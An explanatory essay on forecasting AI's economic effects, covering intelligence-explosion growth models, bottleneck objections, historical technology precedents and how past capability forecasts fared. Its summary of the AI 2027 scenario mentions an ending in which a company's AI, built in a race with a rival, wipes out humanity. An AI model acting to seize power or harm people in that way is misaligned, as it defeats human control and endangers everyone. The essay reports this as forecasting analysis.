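The argument from self-improvement requires less, because AI would only have to replace the thinking of AI researchers. Weaker feedback is common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. Similarly, Newcomen's engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel. But people still had to come up with the improvements. AI could do that work too, so better systems would add research capacity, which would then produce still better systems.

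### How growth could feed on itself

Economists who study long-run growth usually start from ideas, because one person's invention can make everyone more productive. The argument for explosive growth then takes four steps:

1. Researchers produce ideas, and ideas raise output.
2. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more researchers.
3. Money can't quickly produce more human researchers, because people take decades to raise and train.
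4. Money can produce AI researchers, by paying for chips and electricity. Higher output then buys more researchers, who find more ideas, which raise output again.

For most of history, population and ideas formed a similar loop. New ideas about farming made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a 2021 report in which the researcher Tom Davidson added a second loop, with AI systems in place of people. Davidson gave a probability of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time for the economy to be growing by 30% a year by 2100.

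A feedback loop doesn't guarantee explosive growth. Companies have always reinvested their profits in machines, but each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states that explosive growth requires every dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and each doubling of its efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes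 nine months, because twice as many researchers are working on it, and the third takes less than seven. At that rate an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, so something else would have to stop the process. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third takes twenty-seven, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

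A common form of the model expresses this in one equation:

improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. In the example, λ is 1, while β is about 0.58 in the fast case and 1.58 in the slow one.

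Researchers estimate which case applies by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would be enough for progress to accelerate once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which is exactly on the borderline.

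This method treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early language models. If that is wrong, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may not match one great researcher. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem. An experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it, however many researchers are available.

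Besides improving software, AI could speed up its own progress by helping to design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements. Chip production has the highest odds, but it would probably be the slowest loop because it needs factories. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine loops of this kind with the extra money that growth provides for research. In their simulation, which they describe as simple, growth explodes within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of research in other sectors is automated.

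### Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the horse

Some people who reject steam and electricity as precedents instead compare AI with the beginning of agriculture or with the Industrial Revolution as a whole. Others compare human workers with the horses that tractors replaced.

Horses had become more useful as ploughs improved, until tractors could do nearly all of their work. But *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) places hoes, horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite guidance in one long process of automation, with AI as its latest form. For farmers, the tractor was another tool. Comparing people to horses therefore assumes the point in dispute, that AI will leave people with no work worth paying for.

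The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is easier to test, and it implies a much larger change than the comparison with steam. Steam at its peak raised British output per worker by about 8% over twenty years. American growth has averaged roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future*, a later version of the same paper. Over 150 years, growth at that rate multiplies income almost twentyfold.

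Yet the change that began with the Industrial Revolution took 150 years and a long series of technologies, including electricity, cars and computers, and the growth rate stayed about the same throughout. It is therefore a precedent for a very large change but not for a fast one. Forecasters who expect AI to have a greater impact within a decade base nearly all of that speed on the self-improvement argument.

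### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the most detailed forecast of this kind. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to build better ones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes the opening, which is set in mid-2025. Companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents bungle tasks, the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, and few people use them. Meanwhile, specialised agents for coding and research are beginning to change those professions.

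In early 2027 OpenBrain fully automates coding, giving it the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working thirty times as fast as a person. Its research goes only about four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to overcome most of this bottleneck by becoming better than people at the rest of the research too. By the autumn OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress every week, and by the end of 2027 it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI.

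Measured progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and Kokotajlo and Lifland already expected later dates. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. Both still expected superintelligence to follow quickly, about one year later for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland.

The early and late parts of the scenario need different evidence. A forecaster could predict the agents of 2025 well by extending existing trends and still be wrong about what happens once AI does the research. Lifland and Kokotajlo's revised dates come mostly from evidence about the early part, while the predicted year or two between automated coding and superintelligence still depends on the growth model.

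### The bottleneck objection

Jones thinks growth could well accelerate, but he is also one of the main critics of the idea that this will happen soon. He and Christopher Tonetti describe production as a chain of essential tasks, or "weak links", in which the scarcest task limits total output. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Jones points out that computers do certain calculations very fast, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

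The size of the problem depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. It is very high for coal from two different mines and zero for left and right shoes. Below 1, economists call the two things complements. Suppose an economy has two equally important kinds of task, thinking and physical work, with an elasticity of 0.5. The formula given by Jones and Tonetti then becomes:

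output = 1 ÷ (1/T + 1/P)

T is the amount of thinking done and P is the amount of physical work. If both start at 1, output is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If AI makes thinking unlimited, 1/T falls to zero and output rises to 1, only double where it started. The table shows output relative to the starting point and adds a column for an elasticity of 0.2, which is the value Jones and Tonetti use, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

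| Amount of thinking | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubled | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Ten times as much | 1.82 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.19 |

Most of the gain comes early, and making AI a thousand times better after that adds almost nothing. The example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone who used to do the thinking switched to physical work, P would double too, and with an elasticity of 0.5, output would reach four times its original level, which would be a very large but one-time gain.

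Jones and Tonetti simulated the American economy with weak links. Princeton (2026), in notes on a talk about the work, reports that growth could become explosive, but with a 75-year delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the same simulation as showing that output increases by just 4% by 2040.

People who expect explosive growth reply that AI could automate the physical work too. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer depend on human labour, and therefore focuses more on the pace of automation and the arrival of general-purpose robots. In Jones and Tonetti's model, about 2% of tasks are automated each year. Bayesian Investor doubts that the pace will stay there, because the model's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early for newer, more general AI systems to have affected them much. Davidson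 and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

Both sides can accept the same model and still disagree so much because, under the formula, nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. If there are many equally important tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI makes the output of half the tasks unlimited, total output doubles. It is ten times as high when AI does this for 90% of tasks and a hundred times as high at 99%. The limit on total output disappears only at 100%. Slow growth while AI automates the first half of the tasks would therefore not indicate whether the rest will take five years or fifty.

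Some of the last limits on growth may not be shortages of labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and governments may be slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the same limits. But land limits output much less tightly than human labour does. An economy with the same land and no shortage of skilled work could still grow many times larger, so this objection implies that growth has a limit but doesn't show that the limit is near.

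Bottlenecks can also occur inside AI research. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue that producing ideas also involves steps that can hold up the whole process. One such step in AI research is running experiments. OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. Many better methods also help only on larger computers, so a company with a brilliant automated research staff might still have to wait for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

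They also think a short growth spurt is possible. AI is likely to help most where it can check its own results, as in making existing code run faster. But if that code already uses half of what a chip can do, further work can at most double its speed. The spurt would then end unless AI had also begun to improve the harder parts of research.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Companies now use AI throughout their research, but experts disagree about what this means. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe some observers who see full automation approaching and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Settling this would require measuring whether AI is making models improve faster, not just whether researchers use it.

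In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

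By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, told the *Financial Times* on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, and he credited it with the faster pace of releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He gave no measurements, and he added that nothing had changed overnight and that bets the company made six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results.

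Both statements could be true. AI may be doing a growing share of the work behind each model without models improving any faster, because each further improvement is harder to find. A speed-up might also have begun after Google's assessment. But the October finding is better evidence, because it comes from a formal risk assessment, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success to a newspaper.

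Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much gains in capability must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Making training about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. Those 6.5 points must in turn make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% per point.

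To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

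The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they list is tenfold. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for acceleration. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain comes to about 4% per point, too little under either assumption. So the available figures suggest that research wasn't accelerating by itself over that period, but they don't rule it out, and they are little guide to the next two years.

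More recent evidence mostly suggests that AI is contributing more to AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI's increase suggests that it finds AI coding useful, but neither result measures how much faster the next model arrives.

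Forecasters have tended to consider a sharp acceleration unlikely but possible. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which counts both additional computing power and better methods, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. A system could have that ability without tripling the pace of progress, so these forecasts conflict less than they appear to.

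Experts may be underestimating what AI can contribute. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey in which experts forecast scores on a benchmark of hard programming problems, used as a sign of how useful AI might be in its own development. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of fifteen, all with checkable answers, so it is much better evidence about coding than about the judgement needed to choose which experiments to run.

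## The view that past technologies cannot tell us what a new one will be used for

Forecasters who compare AI with electricity or the Industrial Revolution assume that the earlier change is similar enough to learn from. Some economic historians doubt this. They point out that inventors often failed to foresee how people would use their inventions, and that economists chose the usual precedents only after they knew how each had turned out.

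In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that it is often harder for inventors to say what a new invention will be good for than whether it will work. He suggested calling this "ignorance" instead of "uncertainty", because nobody has even roughly informative probabilities for the possible uses. If that is right, a cautious forecast, such as a 30% chance that lawyers will be the main users, has no better basis than a confident one.

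### Why the uses are hard to foresee

New technologies usually arrive in a crude form. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, was over 100 feet long and very unreliable, because it needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at the same time. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, saw no large market for such machines. Nobody has found a record of him saying that the world needed about five computers, as a popular story claims. The number probably comes from 1953, when his son told shareholders that IBM had expected five orders for a new model and received eighteen. Rosenberg defends the elder Watson, who was roughly right about the computers of the time but overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become.

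Scientists made a similar mistake about the jet engine. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

The uses of an invention also depend on other inventions, which may not exist yet. The physicist Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent it because light had never mattered to communications. Retellings often leave out that Bell did apply in 1958, and received a patent titled "Masers and Maser Communications System". Someone had thought of the use, but lasers could carry telephone calls over long distances only through glass fibres much better than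 those of the early 1960s. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, installed in 1988, carried 40,000 and spoiled the prospects of communication satellites, which had looked excellent a few years earlier.

These further inventions can take very different amounts of time, depending on the use. Rosenberg notes that cheap electricity led almost immediately to an industry that used it to make aluminium, but small electric motors took much longer to become common.

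People also tend to see a new technology as an addition to an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s they thought of railways as feeders for canals, useful where the land was too steep to dig one. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was for an improvement in telegraphy, although it also claimed a way of transmitting the human voice. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, wanted to send private messages where nobody could lay a wire, such as between ships and the shore, and expected his customers to be navies, newspapers and steamship companies. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons.

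The phonograph fits this pattern less well than people often claim. In 1878, Thomas Edison published a list of uses for it that included music, talking books for the blind and clocks that announced the time. The usual story, that he invented it for office dictation and never thought of music, is therefore wrong about music. He did put dictation first, though, and spent years trying to sell phonographs to offices without realising that music would be the main use.

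Inventors often start from one narrow problem, which can limit what they expect of the solution. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, built machines to solve scientific equations. In 1956 he said that if the same basic design also suited a department store's billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Medicine has many such cases. Doctors first used beta blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than twenty conditions, some unrelated to the heart.

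Finally, a technology has to be worth its cost to somebody. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew very well but lost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. The American pioneers of the video recorder saw it mainly as equipment for television stations. Some of them saw that households might want one, but Japanese manufacturers were the ones who believed they could make it cheap enough, and they made thousands of small improvements until it was.

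In several of these cases, someone did foresee the use that mattered. David Sarnoff, who later ran the broadcasting company RCA, imagined radio bringing news and music into every home, while Marconi was thinking about ships. This is little help to a forecaster, who would have had to choose between their ideas in advance. But it suggests that "ignorance" is too strong a word, since the right answer was often among the guesses.

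### Soete's reply

The economist Luc Soete, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, questioned its evidence. Historians are most interested in technologies with surprising effects, so their stories would be full of surprises even if people had correctly foreseen the uses of most inventions. Lists of failed AI predictions have the same weakness. Rosenberg admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, but said he had deliberately included many of the most important inventions of the twentieth century.

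Soete also thought that some kinds of research are much more predictable than others. People looking for new drugs work largely by trial and error, while chip designers make fairly steady progress along a known path. Forecasts about AI seem to fit this distinction. Forecasters have predicted what models can do fairly well by extending measured trends, but the uses of chatbots surprised most people.

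Rosenberg himself used electricity as a precedent for computers, noting that it had taken about 40 years to raise productivity in factories. He dated the modern computer from the microprocessor of 1970, and argued that the computer age was only a quarter of a century old and its great benefits might still be to come. Soete asked whether anyone could say "with anything more than faith" that computers would follow electricity's timetable. He cited another economist's argument that computers should spread much faster than the dynamo had, on any simple model of how technologies spread. American productivity growth was speeding up at about the time they were writing. Rosenberg was right that large gains were still to come, but a forecaster who took electricity's 40 years literally would have expected them around 2010, well over a decade late.

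### A label that economists give in hindsight

Other critics object to the idea of a general-purpose technology itself. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2011 that some single-purpose inventions, such as the cotton gin, have had large effects, while some with many purposes, such as the felt-tipped pen, have had hardly any. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that a general-purpose technology must also have no close substitutes, which rules out the pen.

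The boundary is still hard to draw. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, an earlier book by the same three economists, Mokyr (2006) points out that their list includes ships but not screws, although almost every machine contains screws. He adds that the economists admit the term isn't a theory.

Forecasters have more trouble with when to apply the label "general-purpose technology". According to Bekar and colleagues, such technologies typically begin in a crude form with few uses and acquire their other characteristics gradually. There was no exact moment when the electronic computer became one, though it clearly wasn't in 1950 and clearly was by 1990. A forecaster who applied Bekar and colleagues' test in 1950 would have left out the computer.

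Bekar and colleagues think people can sometimes recognise a technology's potential early, as they did with biotechnology and nanotechnology, but potential isn't enough. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers haven't managed to make them efficient enough to spread through the economy. Any average of how long general-purpose technologies take to raise productivity covers only technologies that succeeded, so it leaves out fuel cells.

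Economists also disagree about how many successes there have been. Some accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while DeSantis gives a longer list of proposals that includes cloud computing, 3D printing and blockchain, the kind of shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", because history might be too short to contain so many revolutions. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important so far. Forecasters can therefore reason from two or three cases that nearly everyone accepts, or from a longer list that many experts would dispute.

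Even when a technology is correctly labelled general-purpose, we can infer little about the timing of its effects. In early theories, a general-purpose technology always caused a slowdown in growth, a surge, or both. Bekar and colleagues argue that neither has to happen. They count the laser as a general-purpose technology, although it fitted so easily into existing industries that it caused no great disruption. This weakens the argument Robin Hanson makes in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*. To conclude that AI will take decades because it is a general-purpose technology, Hanson also has to show that it needs as much reorganisation as electricity did, rather than as little as the laser.

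### How the choice of past cases changes the forecast

A forecaster who reasons from past cases has to choose which ones to include, and reasonable choices can give very different answers. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how long generative AI will take to cause a clear jump in national productivity, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. For electricity, the delay was about 40 years, from the first commercial power stations to the 1920s. For steam, Crafts puts the peak effect about 100 years after Watt's invention. The internet has no agreed figure, so this example assumes 13 years, from 1983 to 1996, when American productivity growth accelerated. This assumption gives the internet too much credit, because other computing equipment caused much of the acceleration.

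| Past cases | Average delay | Forecast for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 40 years | 2062 |
| Electricity and the internet | 26.5 years | 2049 |
| Electricity, the internet and steam | 51 years | 2073 |
| Electricity, the internet, fuel cells, nanotechnology, blockchain and 3D printing | none | possibly never |

Adding the internet brings the date forward by 13 years, and adding steam then pushes it back by 24. The last row has no average because four of the six technologies haven't caused a jump in productivity and may never do so. A forecaster could instead use the success rate, which is two out of six. But nanotechnology, blockchain and 3D printing have been on the market for less than 40 years, so they may need more time. Leaving them out raises the rate to two out of three, which doubles the estimated chance of success although nothing about AI has changed.

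Fuel cells may also be a poor match for generative AI, which hundreds of millions of people already use. A better list would contain only technologies that became popular quickly. Some of these would still count as failures if success means a surge in output per hour. Television reached nearly every American home, but economists don't credit it with such a surge.

Even for electricity, the delay between the first commercial power stations and faster productivity growth varied by country. David and Wright compared American factories with those in Britain and Japan. Britain also had a commercial power station by 1882, but it built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factory productivity grew faster in the 1930s than in the late 1920s. Japan's first commercial power station opened in 1887, and productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing nearly doubled in the 1920s, from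 2.2% to 4.3% a year. The delay was over 40 years in Britain and a little over 30 in Japan. David and Wright suggest that late adopters can move faster because they don't have to repeat the pioneers' mistakes. No country has yet reorganised its economy around generative AI, so the slower American case may be a better guide than the Japanese one.

The choice of cases can also depend on the outcome the forecaster is trying to predict. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, writes that general-purpose technologies typically change societies very gradually. But he thinks that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, the closest precedents will be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much work AI will replace before choosing a precedent, and can't use that precedent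 to answer the same question.

### What a comparison can still do

Economists who use these precedents can reply that past cases still help explain what causes delays, even if their dates are a poor guide. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects, but that these were substantially delayed only for steam and electricity. *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, from the University of Sussex, summarises his explanation for the delay, which is that the technology improves in small steps, the equipment gets cheaper only gradually, and firms need time to reorganise.

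Economists can check whether each of these causes applies to generative AI without knowing when its effects will arrive. They can measure how often models make mistakes, how much it costs to use a model for a given task, and how many firms have changed their procedures. If models quickly become cheap and reliable, the main causes of steam's delay will no longer apply, and a forecaster who still expects a long delay will have to show that the need to reorganise is holding firms back.

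*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* makes a similar distinction. It says that economic models give little insight into when the next big idea will raise productivity, but that once people have identified the technology, the models can help explain when firms will adopt it and for what purpose. The firms that can invent their own uses for it at the lowest cost are likely to adopt it first. The paper also stresses that each technology supplies something different, such as power for steam and communication for the internet.

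Past cases can also rule things out. Joel Mokyr, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, compared technological change to evolution. Biologists can't predict which species will appear, but they can say that a 300-pound insect wouldn't survive. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could hardly have predicted the assembly line, but could have worked out that a factory using motors only to save coal could never save more than its coal bill, which was at most a few per cent of its costs. Mokyr added that people who expect to lose from an invention may fight it, a cause of delay that Rosenberg had left out. Angry neighbours burned down some inventors' workshops and drove the inventors away.

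To be useful, a comparison between AI and an earlier technology has to specify five things:

1. Whether it predicts capability, adoption, use or effect, and in which country and industry.
2. Which events mark the start and the end of the delay.
3. How the forecaster chose the past cases, using a rule that would also have picked out failures.
4. What caused the delay in those cases, and why the same cause should apply now.
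5. What result would show that the comparison was wrong.

The forecast "AI will be slow, as electricity was" meets none of these conditions. A forecaster could say that American insurers who merely give their staff a chatbot will gain little, like manufacturers who attached electric motors to their old shafts, while those who redesign how they handle claims will settle at least 20% more claims per employee within five years of starting. The history of electricity gives a reason to expect a difference between the two groups, but the 20% and the five years would have to come from other evidence, such as trials at a few insurers. If insurers who only added a chatbot gained just as much, the comparison with electric motors would be wrong, at least for insurance.

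## How accurate have forecasts of model capability been?

Forecasts of AI capability come closest to meeting these conditions, because a benchmark score is a number published on a known date. Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2021, and many of the dates they cover have now passed. Most forecasters underestimated progress, but the size of the error varied a lot by group and question.

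In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would reach on two benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. They came closer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where they expected 57% and the best model got 67.5%. Forecasts for June 2023 were better, though several groups still underestimated the scores.

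### The 2022 tournament and the Brier score

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers mainly wanted to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, but they also included short-term questions about technology. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four things AI later did.

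| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score models reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score models reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, both much worse than always answering 50%. If no AI system had reached the gold standard, the same forecasts would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, both nearly perfect.

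The experts did better on this event, but a single event is weak evidence that they are better forecasters. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, and events with that chance should happen about once in 43 tries. If each group had given its Olympiad probability to 43 unrelated events and exactly one had happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.023 and the experts' 0.027. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters would be ahead overall despite doing worse on the event that happened.

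The other three AI questions do count against the superforecasters. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Anyone who underestimated it would get all four wrong, so these misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. Across the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

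The participants were much too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

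Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the recent trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result suggests a useful test for expert forecasts about AI, which is whether they are more accurate than extrapolating from past scores.

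### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Forecasts made only a year ahead have done better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI later helped analyse the answers. The 421 respondents came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

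The table compares the median forecast for the end of 2025 with the result. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some starting scores have two values.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real problems in software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
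| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath forecast of 40% relied heavily on people who had already seen o3's jump in performance. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that, before 2025 began, o3 had already beaten the median forecast of people who answered before its announcement. The OSWorld forecast was further off than it looks, because respondents expected a gain of about 36 points and models gained 48.

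Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low argued that the tasks were hard, without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench were too high. They reasoned that companies were working hard to improve on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once models pass 50%. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and couldn't fully explain why the best model stopped at 81%, even though 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

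The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued, apparently correctly, that models wouldn't help experts invent truly new threats. But under OpenAI's definition, a model counted as "high" risk if it could either do that or give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

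People who expected human-level machines by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than other forecasters did, but they were no more accurate, and perhaps slightly less. Similarly, participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to their views on long-term risk. A good one-year forecaster may therefore have no special insight into the next ten years.

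### The expert panel's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to produce a longer record of forecasts that it can score. The panel's 339 experts answer the same questions as about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

Murphy and colleagues score probabilities with the Brier score. For quantities, such as a benchmark result, each panelist gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The low estimate should have a 25% chance of being too high, so the scoring rule penalises it three times as heavily for being too high as for being too low by the same amount. This encourages honest answers, because panelists get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

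Most of the questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have final answers, but some forecasts have already proved wrong. In the summer of 2025 the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, it had reached 94% by September 2026, little more than a year after the forecast.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, the benchmark of hard programming problems, failed even sooner, when a model reached the experts' 2030 figure within weeks. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about it thought the jump looked bigger than it was, because the four best earlier models had each solved only one of the fifteen problems but had solved three between them. The new model solved five.

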